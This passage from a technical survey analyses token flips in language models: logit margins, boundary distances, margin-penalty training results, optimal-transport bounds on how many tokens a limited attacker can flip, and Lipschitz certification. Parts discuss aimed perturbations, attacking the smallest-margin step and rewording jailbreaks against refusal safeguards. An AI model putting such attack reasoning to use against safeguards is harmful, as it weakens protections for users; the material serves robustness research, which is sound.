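The exact flip condition also holds for attacks, since it makes no assumption about the source of the disturbance. The flip-probability model averages over random disturbances, so it does not describe ones an attacker chooses. Its factor of one half, for example, disappears when the attacker picks which token gains. An attacker can also look for the step with the smallest margin, and with $\rho = 0.1$, an answer of 5,000 tokens contains about five margins below 0.01. Not every flip is useful to an attacker, and an attacker who can only write text has limited control over the disturbance. But a reworded prompt can move the hidden state much further than rounding does, so a margin large enough to withstand rounding may offer little protection against attacks.

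Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested aimed disturbances in a different kind of language model, a continuous diffusion model. It starts with random vectors for a whole passage and gradually removes the noise. A network then converts the vectors into tokens, taking the surrounding vectors into account. Du and Ma added disturbances of four sizes to the vectors, some in random directions and others in the direction that most quickly helped the strongest rival token. No token flipped in five of the 11 conditions with random directions, while every disturbance caused a flip in two of the 11 conditions with aimed disturbances.

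Du and Ma conclude that the margin between the top two tokens "is not a calibrated flip probability". In the nine aimed conditions where some tokens flipped and others did not, the margin alone had an AUROC between 0.423 and 0.859, so at worst it ranked the flips less well than chance. They also tested a score that included the size of the disturbance and divided the margin by the network's local sensitivity, the rate at which a small change closes the margin. Its AUROC was between 0.806 and 1.000. When they combined the margin alone with the size of the disturbance, the score's advantage shrank to between 0.004 and 0.075, and in four of the nine conditions it could have been due to chance.

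Sensitivity matters because the size of a margin alone does not determine how large a disturbance must be to flip the token. If a network doubles all its logits, every margin doubles, but the same disturbances flip the tokens. Dividing the margin by the sensitivity removes this effect, as does dividing by the separation between token vectors in the boundary-distance formula. That separation is the same for every hidden state at the last step of an ordinary language model, but the sensitivity of Du and Ma's network varies from point to point, so a measurement at one point may not hold a short distance away. Of 198 aimed disturbances that were smaller than the estimated distance to the boundary, 27 still flipped the token.

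## Training a model to widen its margins

Flips caused by rounding occur mostly at small margins, so a model with fewer small margins should give more stable outputs. A few hundred training steps are enough to enlarge a model's margins, but whether this stabilizes its outputs depends on how the margins grew, because training can widen every margin without moving any decision boundary.

### Larger logits, same boundaries

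Suppose training multiplies every token vector, and any biases, by the same factor $c > 1$. For the winner $i$ and any rival $j$,

$$z_i' - z_j' = c\,(z_i - z_j),$$

$$\frac{z_i' - z_j'}{\|w_i' - w_j'\|} = \frac{c\,(z_i - z_j)}{c\,\|w_i - w_j\|} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}.$$

Every margin grows by a factor of $c$, and every boundary distance stays the same. With $c = 2$, the margin of 1.1 in the chess example becomes 2.2, and the probability of "Yes" rises from 75% to 90%. Sampling produces fewer "No" answers, just as it would at half the temperature. But greedy decoding picks the same token, and that choice is no harder to disturb.

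Training could instead lengthen the final hidden state by a factor $c$, for instance by raising the gains in the last normalisation. The boundary distance then grows by the same factor, but so does any disturbance from earlier layers. Rescaling doesn't protect against rounding either, since floating-point errors grow roughly in proportion to the size of the numbers.

Ordinary training sometimes widens a model's margins. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability of the correct token. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once small networks had fitted all their training examples, further updates mainly scaled up the logits, which lowered the loss without changing any prediction. On ordinary text, a model's top token is often wrong, and scaling up the logits raises the loss on those errors, which limits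 the scaling. A loss that directly rewards wider margins weakens that limit.

Larger logits can make an image classifier look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, examined a training method that had stopped existing attacks by enlarging the logits. They scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the model to give the wrong label they had chosen for 96.4% of images. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, explain why such attacks fail at first. The attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and when one logit is far ahead of the others, rounding can turn the loss into zero and leave the gradient uninformative. An image classifier that they trained for a million steps appeared to become robust, but almost none of that robustness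 remained when the logits were rescaled before the attack.

A margin loss needs something to stop it from inflating the logits, such as a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) limits the logits themselves. Its loss squeezes each logit smoothly into the range from −100 to 100 and requires the correct class to lead by a chosen share of that range. Yayla and Kumar tested it on image classifiers by flipping random bits in the stored weights. With 1% of bits flipped, accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher than after standard training. Inflated weights are unlikely to explain the gain, because a flipped bit changes a weight in proportion to the range of values the number format has to cover.

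### Two margin losses on a 4-billion-parameter model

Brett trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on a collection of Wikipedia articles for a further 200 steps, with one passage per step. The loss was cross-entropy plus a margin term with weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{margin}}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\operatorname{mean}\big(m(h) \mid m(h) < \text{threshold}\big).$$

Here $m(h)$ is the logit margin, so the term rewards wider margins wherever they are below the threshold. Other runs replaced it with a term based on the Fisher metric $G$:

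$$L_{\text{Fisher}} = -\mathbb{E}_h \sum_{i \ne j} p_i\, p_j \sqrt{(\tilde{w}_i - \tilde{w}_j)^\top G\, (\tilde{w}_i - \tilde{w}_j)}.$$

The sum covers the five tokens with the highest logits, and $\tilde{w}_i$ is token $i$'s vector scaled to unit length. Neither term depends on which token is correct. In the table, which covers 256,577 positions, a position is corrected if its top token changed from wrong to right and damaged if it changed from right to wrong.

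| Added term | Weight | Median margin | Margins below 0.5 | Corrected | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 1.03 | 30.0% | | |
| Margin | 0.1 | 1.29 | 23.6% | 16,358 | 5,716 |
| Margin | 0.3 | 1.57 | 18.0% | 16,680 | 7,910 |
| Margin | 1.0 | 1.93 | 6.2% | 16,719 | 39,108 |
| Fisher | 0.15 | 1.17 | 27.1% | 16,195 | 5,317 |
| Fisher | 0.6 | 1.32 | 25.0% | 16,327 | 5,356 |
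| Fisher | 2.0 | 1.63 | 21.4% | 15,350 | 5,842 |

At a weight of 0.6, the Fisher term raised the median margin by 28%, and the average score on six benchmarks stayed at 63.2%. The direct margin term widened margins more, but at a weight of 1.0 it damaged more than twice as many positions as it corrected.

The corrections probably have little to do with either term. Their number barely changes between weights of 0.1 and 1.0, which suggests that they come from the cross-entropy loss shared by all the runs. At a Fisher weight of 0.6, 84% of the net corrections fell on tokens that occur at least 100 times in the text, which make up only about 57% of positions. Punctuation, symbols and spaces accounted for 66% of the net corrections, including the "@" and "=" signs that this collection uses for formatting. The model may simply have learned the collection's conventions.

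A run without the added term would show how much that term contributed. Brett did not do one, arguing that the steady rise of the margins with the Fisher weight $\lambda$ serves the same purpose. That argument works for only part of the margin gain. A straight line fitted to the median margins at $\lambda$ = 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6 gives about 1.13 at $\lambda$ = 0, compared with 1.03 before training. On this rough estimate, ordinary training produced a third of the 28% gain.

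It is also odd that the Fisher term widens margins, because it favours narrower ones when the token vectors are fixed. If only two tokens have appreciable probability, $p$ and $1-p$, the reward is proportional to $(p(1-p))^{3/2}$, which is largest when the two are equally likely. But the term also rewards moving the vectors of competing tokens apart, and Brett's training updated those vectors. Greater separation can widen the margins, but the boundary distances need not grow, because the distance formula divides by the separation.

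The margin statistics for the Fisher run at 0.6 are close to what uniform rescaling would produce. If every original margin had grown by 28%, about 24% would be below 0.5 and the coefficient of the linear law would fall from 0.76 to 0.60, compared with measured values of 25% and 0.61. Training did more than rescale, since the top token changed at 19% of positions, but the margin statistics are not evidence that the boundary distances grew. The direct margin term at 0.3 did widen small margins disproportionately, leaving 18% of margins below 0.5, whereas uniform growth would have left about 21%. But for margins between 1 and 2, the share of correct top tokens fell from 46.6% to 37.5%, so a margin of that size became weaker evidence that the token was right.

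Brett measured all these margins on the collection that the training passages came from, although those 200 passages make up at most 8% of it. More seriously, Brett did not test the trained models with noise, rewordings or any other disturbance, so the experiment shows that training can easily widen margins but not that it makes outputs more stable.

### A penalty matched to rounding error

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did test stability, by counting the tokens that flip when a prompt runs in a batch instead of alone. They added a penalty for margins below a threshold $m$:

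$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; m - (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})\big),$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits. Steps with a margin above $m$ incur no penalty. To choose $m$, the researchers measured how much batching changes the margin, took the 99.9th percentile, and doubled it. They doubled it because the top logit might fall while the runner-up rises. However, they had measured the change in the margin itself, which already includes both movements.

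Doubling was still a good choice in practice. In a base model with 0.5 billion parameters, it gave the largest reduction in risky steps (those with margins below the 99.9th percentile) relative to the increase in perplexity. It reduced risky steps by 20.5% and raised perplexity by 2.2%. A threshold four times as high removed 63.3% of risky steps but raised perplexity by 39.5%.

For the main test, the researchers trained the instruction-tuned version of this model on GSM8K, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the number of flips by 35%, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between running alone and in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 35.9% to 33.1%. With lower thresholds, accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.4 points, differences small enough to be due to chance.

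Rescaling cannot explain this improvement, because it would have enlarged the rounding errors along with all the margins, and the 99.9th percentile of the errors stayed at 0.75. The 5th percentile of the margins rose from 0.375 to 0.5, while the 95th fell from 13.9 to 12.0. Training left fewer very small margins and reduced some of the largest, which were bigger than protection against rounding required.

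The flips that remained occurred at the same margins as before, with a median of 0.125. Training reduces the number of steps near a boundary, but the hardware determines how large a margin rounding can overcome. A system such as MarginGate would therefore need about the same threshold to catch every flip, but would have somewhat fewer steps to check.

An earlier version of the penalty rewarded the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative, but the median margin fell from 1.125 to 0.625. When the correct token ranked third or seventh, training raised its logit until it was close to the top token's, which created new near-ties. The final penalty instead rewards the lead of whichever token ranks first, right or wrong, which may partly explain why accuracy fell.

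The benefit was also narrow, since training on mathematics did not make the model's programs more stable. The researchers tried eight models, all with fewer than about 0.5 billion parameters. Three did not respond as expected, and the researchers could not identify why. Ordinary training on relevant text is a strong alternative. In a separate test, it reduced flips by 22% without any penalty and also improved perplexity.

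### Typos, distractions and reformatted questions

A margin penalty can also target robustness to changes in the text. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions altered with typos, distracting text or format changes. Their penalty applies mainly when the correct option is behind or only slightly ahead, and it grows when probability repeatedly goes to the same wrong options. To suit each model's logits, they set the threshold for "slightly ahead" at the 25th percentile of margins on altered questions held back from training.

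The main measure was accuracy on altered questions for the answer option the model handled worst. Rescaling the logits cannot improve this accuracy because it doesn't change any answers. Including altered questions in the training data alone raised the accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points across the three models and two question sets. Adding the penalty raised it by a further 3 points, and accuracy on unaltered questions changed by at most about 1 point.

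The gain of 3 points is uncertain because each result comes from only three training runs, which often differed by several points. Much of the improvement in the worst option appeared only when Li and colleagues added another term, which penalised changes in the predictions when they altered the question and slightly disturbed the weights. Training on the expected kinds of alteration thus improved robustness far more than widening the margins did.

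### A margin inside the attention mechanism

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, use "margin" for the distance to a different kind of boundary. Attention is the part of a layer that combines information from earlier positions. It computes a weighted average of their vectors, with weights that depend on the vector at the current position. The researchers treat the current vector $x_t$ as this average plus noise. If each vector is a single number, the noise changes with $x_t$ at the rate

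$$m_t = 1 - a V_t,$$

where $V_t$ is the weighted variance of the values being averaged and $a$ is a learned constant. When $m_t$ is close to zero, a tiny change in the noise can correspond to a very large change in $x_t$. The researchers call $m_t$ the margin and the positions with the smallest margins support tokens. This margin does not depend on the logits, so it can be large even where two tokens tie.

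They trained small models with 27.5 million parameters from scratch, adding a penalty of $-\log|m_t|$ in the version for full-length vectors. They computed the penalty in a separate attention layer applied to the input vectors, not in the model's own 12 layers. Clean perplexity on Wikipedia text was almost the same with the penalty (15.57) as without it (15.53). At the highest level of random noise tested on the input vectors, perplexity rose 365-fold with the penalty and 776-fold without it. On a collection of simple books, it rose 131-fold with the penalty and 413-fold without it.

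The Wikipedia result is less impressive than it looks, because the model with the penalty was nearly useless too. Its 365-fold increase gives a perplexity of about 5,700, and guessing uniformly among its 8,192 tokens would give 8,192. On the books, the corresponding perplexities were about 1,400 with the penalty and 4,400 without it, which is a more meaningful difference.

It is also unclear whether the larger margin caused the improvement. Robustness was best at the smallest penalty weight and gradually worsened as the weight increased. The improvement may instead come from longer input vectors, which noise of a fixed size disturbs proportionally less. If $a$ is negative, the penalty rewards spreading the vectors further apart. Scaling the noise to the length of each model's input vectors would distinguish between the two explanations.

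## What optimal transport adds

The boundary distance describes a single hidden state, but the share of tokens an attacker could flip depends on the distribution of all the model's hidden states. Optimal transport studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. It describes greedy decoding exactly, though this description has no bearing on robustness. It also gives the highest flip rate an attacker can cause with a limited budget, and the lowest error any classifier can reach under attack.

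### Moving mass at the lowest cost

Suppose two bakeries on a straight road, at kilometres 0 and 1, have 100 loaves each, and shops at kilometres 1 and 2 need 100 loaves each. Under one plan, every loaf moves 1 km. Under another, the bakery at kilometre 1 supplies the shop there, and the other bakery's loaves move 2 km. The average distance is 1 km under both plans. If the plans are compared by average squared distance instead, the first gives 1 km² and the second gives 2 km².

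A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much mass goes from each starting point to each destination. As Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, explains, optimal transport compares distributions by asking how mass should move between them. When the cost of a move is its distance, the lowest possible average cost is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, $W_1$. For order $p$, the average covers the $p$-th power of the distance, and a root converts the result back into a distance:

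$$W_p(\mu, \nu) = \Big(\min_{\text{plans}} \mathbb{E}\, \|x - y\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $x$ is the starting point of a piece of mass and $y$ is its destination. As $p$ grows, the longest moves count for more, and $W_\infty$ is the length of the longest move in the plan that makes that move as short as possible. If 99 of 100 loaves are already in the right place and the last one has to travel 1 km, $W_1$ is 0.01 km, $W_2$ is 0.1 km and $W_\infty$ is 1 km.

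### Token regions as transport cells

Token regions form a power diagram, in which each region has a point, called its site, and a weight. A location belongs to the region with the smallest squared distance to its site after subtracting the weight. For greedy decoding, the sites can be the token vectors $w_i$, with weights $\|w_i\|^2 + 2b_i$, because

$$\|h - w_i\|^2 - \left(\|w_i\|^2 + 2b_i\right) = \|h\|^2 - 2\,(w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

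The token with the highest logit therefore has the smallest value on the left. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) prove the same result with sites $w_i/2$ and weights $b_i + \|w_i\|^2/4$, which produce identical regions.

The regions also stay the same if every token vector shifts by the same amount, because all logits then change equally. In the three-token example, B's vector (1, 1.5) lies in C's region. Adding (−2, −2.13) to all three vectors moves B's site to (−1, −0.63), in B's own region, without moving any boundary. Ma and Wolfinger look for hierarchies of meaning, starting from the intuition that the region of a broader concept contains the sites of narrower ones. Such a hierarchy depends on the positions of the sites, which the model's outputs alone do not determine.

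The same regions appear in semi-discrete transport, which moves a continuous distribution onto a finite set of points. For example, the distribution could be customers spread over a city, and the points a few shops with limited stock. If all customers go to the nearest shop, the most central one may run out. Raising its prices sends some customers elsewhere, and with the right prices every shop sells exactly its stock. Each customer then chooses the shop with the lowest sum of travel cost and price. *Semi-discrete unbalanced optimal transport and quantization* (2018) describes the resulting plan, which divides space into one cell per point and sends all the mass in each cell to its point. If the travel cost is the squared distance, the cells form a power diagram, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes. A high price corresponds to a low weight. Unlike in an ordinary Voronoi diagram,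 a shop with a high enough price can lie outside its own cell, as *Bayesian Sphere-on-Sphere Regression with Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) illustrates.

### Greedy decoding as an optimal map

For greedy decoding, the mass is the distribution of hidden states and the destinations are the token vectors. The highest logit,

$$\varphi(h) = \max_i\,(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

is a convex function of $h$, because it is the maximum of linear functions. Within token $i$'s region its gradient is $w_i$, so taking the gradient sends each hidden state to the vector of the winning token. Among all rules that use each token equally often, this one has the lowest average squared distance between a hidden state and its destination.

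The proof is short. Let $i$ be the token that greedy decoding picks at $h$, and $j$ the token that some other rule picks there. Since $i$ has the highest logit,

$$w_i \cdot h + b_i \ge w_j \cdot h + b_j.$$

We now average both sides over all hidden states. Both rules choose any given token equally often, so the average bias cancels, and the average of $w_i \cdot h$ is at least the average of $w_j \cdot h$. The average squared distance to the destination is the average of $\|h\|^2$, plus the average squared length of the destination, minus twice the average dot product. The first two averages are the same for both rules, so greedy decoding has the lowest average squared distance.

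Greedy decoding is optimal only among rules that choose each token as often as it does. For example, the state (1, 1.5) coincides with B's vector, so sending it to B would have zero transport cost, but greedy decoding sends it to C. Ordinary semi-discrete transport fixes the share of states each token receives and solves for the weights, whereas in a language model the weights are fixed and determine the shares.

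Softmax solves a smoothed version of the same problem, in which a hidden state can split its mass among several tokens and an even split is rewarded. The temperature $T$ sets the size of the reward. The function $T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$ replaces the highest logit, and its gradient is the probability-weighted average of the token vectors. At a temperature of 1, the state (2, 1) goes to about (1.29, 1.10) instead of to A's vector (2, 0). *Semi-dual Regularized Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that this kind of smoothing makes the semi-discrete problem easier to solve numerically by turning it into the minimisation of a smooth function.

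None of this is evidence of robustness, because the proof uses only the rule "pick the highest $w_i \cdot h + b_i$" and so applies equally to an untrained model with random token vectors. The transport cost also depends on the distance from a hidden state to a token vector, whereas a flip depends on the distance to a boundary. Doubling the length of every token vector in the example raises the squared distance from (2, 1) to A's vector from 1 to 5 but leaves the boundary distance at 0.225.

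*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) uses these cells in a model that predicts several tokens in one pass. The model receives a random vector for each upcoming position, which determines the token it should choose there. During training, 512 fixed random vectors are divided among the most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so if Yes has a probability of 75% and No 25%, Yes gets 384 vectors and No gets 128. Each vector goes to the token with the highest dot product plus offset. The fitting procedure raises the offset of any token with too few vectors and lowers the offset of any token with too many, using softmax assignments at a falling temperature. The resulting shares differed from their targets by less than 0.3% on average.

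After instruction tuning, versions with 1.3 billion parameters generally answered 2.3 to 5.7 times as fast as an ordinary model with the same training, with broadly similar scores. Optimal transport is useful in this system because it finds the unknown offsets from the given shares. But the cells contain random vectors, so their boundaries do not indicate how easily a disturbance to a hidden state would change a token.

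### How many tokens a limited attacker can flip

If an attacker can move each hidden state by at most $\varepsilon$ in any direction, they can flip every state whose boundary distance is below $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case flip rate is the share of such states. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves that the worst-case loss is the same whether the limit of $\varepsilon$ applies to how far each point moves or to the $W_\infty$ distance between the original and disturbed distributions.

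A limit on the average move, which corresponds to $W_1$, gives the attacker more freedom than a limit on each move. Take four hidden states with boundary distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2. If each state can move by at most 0.2, the attacker can flip only the first, for a flip rate of 25%. If the average move can be 0.2, the four moves can total 0.8. Flipping the first two states uses 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to flip the third with probability 0.5, so the expected flip rate is 62.5%.

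Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that this strategy is the best one. They wanted to know how far an estimated risk, such as an insurer's probability of ruin, could be wrong if the assumed distribution was slightly off. In the worst case, the mass closest to the dangerous set moves first. The cutoff $u$ is the distance at which the total cost reaches the budget $r$:

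$$\int_{d(h) \le u} d(h)\, d\mu(h) = r,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of hidden states and $d(h)$ is the boundary distance. Their theorem concerns moves into one fixed set, whereas a flip depends on which token won at the start. It still applies if each state carries a label with its original token, and the dangerous set contains every state where another token ties with or beats the labelled one.

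By the linear law, the share of states within a small distance $u$ of a boundary is about $au$ for some coefficient $a$. Flipping all of them costs $\int_0^u a t\, dt = a u^2/2$. Setting this equal to $r$ gives a cutoff of $u = \sqrt{2r/a}$ and a flip rate of

$$a u = \sqrt{2 a r}.$$

If the limit applies to the root mean square of the moves, which corresponds to $W_2$, the same calculation gives $(3a^2r^2)^{1/3}$. The table uses Brett's coefficient of 0.762 for Qwen3.5-4B-Base on Wikipedia text. That coefficient describes margins, so the limits apply to how much the gap between the winner and the runner-up shrinks, measured in logits.

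| Limit | Applied to each state | Applied to the root mean square | Applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 26% | 39% |

The figures for the two averaged limits in the bottom row are somewhat too high, because the linear law overestimates the share of margins below larger thresholds. An estimate from the percentiles Brett measured gives a flip rate of roughly 35% for an average limit of 0.1, instead of 39%.

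When the average disturbance is limited to 0.01, the attacker never closes a gap of more than 0.16 logits. The average stays low because 88% of the states do not move. A disturbance that looks harmless on average can therefore flip one token in eight, so a report of an attack's size should include the largest disturbance or the full distribution as well as the mean.

Widening the margins also helps less against an average limit, because the flip rate then falls only with the square root of the coefficient $a$. Brett's Fisher training at a weight of 0.6 lowered $a$ from 0.76 to 0.61. Taken at face value, this reduces the flip rate by 20% under a limit on each state but by only 11% under an average limit. Coefficients are lower when models write their own answers. With $a = 0.1$, 0.1% of tokens flip under a limit of 0.01 on each state, and 4.5% flip under an average limit of 0.01.

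These are the worst-case rates when an attacker knows every boundary distance and can move each hidden state directly toward its nearest boundary. Nobody can do that by writing prompts alone.

### Errors that no classifier can avoid

The flip rate describes one model with fixed boundaries. A better model might have its boundaries elsewhere, so the flip rate doesn't show how robust a classifier could be on the same data.

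*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a lower bound on any two-class classifier's error under attack by pairing inputs from different classes. If an attacker can change both inputs in a pair into the same input, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. An attacker who can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$ can do this to any pair at most $2\varepsilon$ apart by moving both inputs to the midpoint.

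Suppose one class has inputs at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the other has inputs at 2, 4 and 9, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The input at 4 can pair with the one at 5, and the input at 2 can pair with either 0 or 1. The maximum number of pairs is two, so every classifier makes at least two errors on the six inputs under attack. A classifier that assigns the intervals from −1 to 2 and from 4 to 6 to the first class makes exactly two. Without an attack, a classifier could get all six right.

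For two equally common classes, the lowest possible error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D),$$

where $D$ is the smallest share of each class that remains unpaired. In the example, one of three inputs in each class remains unpaired, so $D$ is 1/3 and the lowest error is also 1/3. $D$ is an optimal transport cost, in which a move costs nothing up to a distance of $2\varepsilon$ and 1 beyond it. Bhagoji and colleagues and Pydi and Jog both prove that the formula is exact, so the best classifier does reach this error. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, it gives the ordinary error caused by overlap between the classes.

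The formula is easy to evaluate for two round Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 apart. Bhagoji and colleagues show that a flat boundary halfway between the centres, at a distance of 2 from each, is optimal here. The lowest error is 2.3% without an attack, 16% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 50% for $\varepsilon = 2$, when the attacker can make the two distributions coincide. The same boundary is best for every attack size in this case, but the best boundary may depend on $\varepsilon$ if the attacker's limit has a different shape from the data. For instance, an attacker who can change every number in the input by up to $\varepsilon$ can erase any feature whose class averages differ by less than $2\varepsilon$. A robust classifier has to ignore such features, even though they improve accuracy without an attack.

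Limiting the average move instead of each move also raises the lowest possible error. Suppose one class is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all inputs of the other are at 0. If each input can move at most 0.25, only the half of the first class below 0.5 can pair with the second class, so the lowest error is 25%. If only the average move within each class is limited to 0.25, the attacker can halve every position in the first class and spread the second evenly from 0 to 0.5. The classes then look identical, and the lowest error is 50%. Pydi and Jog use the same two classes with a limit of 0.75 and give a lowest error of 37.5% when the limit applies to each input. That must be a mistake, because no two inputs are more than 1 apart, and their formula gives 50%.

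Pydi and Jog also derive a lower limit on the error from the Wasserstein distance between the classes:

$$\text{error} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \left(\frac{W_p}{2\varepsilon}\right)^p\right).$$

This version is simpler but often weak. In the last example, $W_1$ is 0.5, so with a limit of 0.4 on each input, the inequality guarantees only that the error is at least 19%, while the true minimum is 40%.

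### How close trained image classifiers come to the limit

Bhagoji and colleagues compared the limit with the error of real classifiers on three image datasets. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, checked which images from different classes were within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and used an algorithm to form as many pairs of these as possible. They then trained networks on attacked images and measured the networks' error under attack.

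The networks made more errors than the limit requires, and the gap grew with the size of the attack. It was largest for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Training on these images stopped working beyond an attack size of 1.5, although the classes were so far apart that only much larger attacks would force a classifier to guess. The distances between the images therefore did not prevent the networks from being robust.

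That conclusion holds only for the sampled images. In high dimensions, random samples tend to be far apart even when they come from the same distribution. Samples from two identical classes might therefore contain no close pairs. The calculated limit would then be zero, even though no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. A limit calculated from samples is too low on average. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead derives explicit limits from the high-dimensional geometry of each class's distribution.

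### What the limit would need for prompts

The formula could give how often any safeguard must wrongly refuse harmless prompts or wrongly comply with harmful ones, but this would require a measure of distance between texts that reflects their meaning.

The number of changed words is not a suitable distance for the formula. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, so an attacker who can change one word can turn either into the other. Under the formula, this pair would be an unavoidable error, but a good safeguard can answer the first and refuse the second. Conversely, translating the second question into Zulu changes every word but leaves the request the same.

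The difficulty comes from the definition of an error. Pydi and Jog distinguish between judging an answer by the input's original label and by the correct label after the input is changed. Their formula uses the original label. This is reasonable for pictures, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but changing one word of a prompt can change the right response. If we instead judge answers by the correct label after the change, a classifier that is right about every text has zero error, no matter how large the attack.

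A suitable distance would be short between rewordings of the same request and long between requests that deserve different responses. Bhagoji and colleagues' version of the theorem can use a list of the texts an attacker can reach from each prompt instead of a distance. But if every permitted rewording preserves whether a request is harmful, a harmful prompt and a harmless one can't be reworded into the same text. All prompts then remain unpaired, so $D$ is 1 and the unavoidable error is zero. Jailbreaks that only reword a request would then be failures of the particular model, which a better one could avoid.

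The limit would be above zero where harm depends on the user's purpose rather than the text. A worried parent and a poisoner may both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and no safeguard based only on the question can treat them differently. Attackers can increase this overlap by wording their requests as a chemist would. The formula would also have to require pairs to be within $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$, because ordinary users do not disguise their questions. It would also have to account for harmful requests being much rarer than harmless ones, because it assumes that both are equally common.

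Hidden states are vectors, so using them avoids the problem of measuring distances between texts. One could pair the final hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts exactly as Bhagoji and colleagues paired images. The result would limit how robust any classifier that reads those states could be, including one that decides whether to refuse, but only against changes made directly to the hidden states. Applying this limit to prompts would require knowing how far a rewording can move the final hidden state.

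## Carrying a margin back from the last layer to the prompt

The layers between the prompt and the final hidden state determine how far a rewording can move that state. If they enlarge a change at most tenfold, a boundary distance of 0.2 guarantees that no change smaller than 0.02 at the first layer flips the token. If they can enlarge it a millionfold, that threshold drops to 0.0000002, and the distance guarantees almost nothing. For transformers, the attention-based networks behind nearly all language models, the upper bounds that researchers can prove on this enlargement are usually far too high to be useful.

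### The certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Let $f$ be the whole network, which turns the vectors of the prompt's tokens into logits. A disturbance $\delta$ to those vectors changes the logits by a vector $\Delta z$ whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|$. The winner's lead over a rival $j$ changes by

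$$\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j = (e_i - e_j) \cdot \Delta z,$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_i - e_j$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the lead can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. With a logit margin of $m$, the token therefore cannot flip if

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Its main advantage, as Brau and colleagues explain, is that anyone who knows $L$ can certify an output by running the model once. But a large $L$ makes the radius tiny. If $L$ is 1,000, Brett's median margin of 1.03 gives a certified radius of only 0.0007.

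The boundary distance $d(h)$ gives a slightly better bound. If $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the unembedding, a disturbance $\delta$ moves the final hidden state by at most $K\|\delta\|$, so no disturbance shorter than $d(h)/K$ can flip the token. This bound uses the actual separations between token vectors, whereas multiplying $K$ by the unembedding's Lipschitz constant assumes the worst case. It still requires bounding $K$, which is the hard part.

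A classifier can have a large margin but a tiny radius. Brau and colleagues compare two image classifiers on the same photograph. The ordinary one has a margin of 10.2, but changing the pixels by a distance of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. The margin falls by an average of 146 per unit of distance, so the classifier's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. The other classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

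### Why the constant is hard to bound

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is computationally hard, so researchers compute an upper bound instead, usually by bounding each layer's constant and multiplying the bounds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. For multiplication by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

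The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly exceed the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together the two layers leave every vector unchanged, so their true combined constant is 1.

Transformers worsen the problem because each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that if the block $g$ has constant $L_g$, then $x + g(x)$ can have a constant as high as $1 + L_g$. Even a block with a constant of 1 can therefore double the bound. A model with 32 layers has 64 such blocks, half for attention and half for the feed-forward networks that process each position separately. Doubling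 64 times gives about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and a margin of 1.03 would then certify a radius of $4 \times 10^{-20}$.

Standard attention has no finite constant at all, because it multiplies its inputs by one another. Suppose each position's vector is a single number, two earlier positions hold $R$ and $-R$, and the current position holds $x$. If we ignore the current position's own contribution, the attention weights are proportional to $e^{aRx}$ and $e^{-aRx}$ for some learned constant $a$, and the output is

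$$R \tanh(aRx).$$

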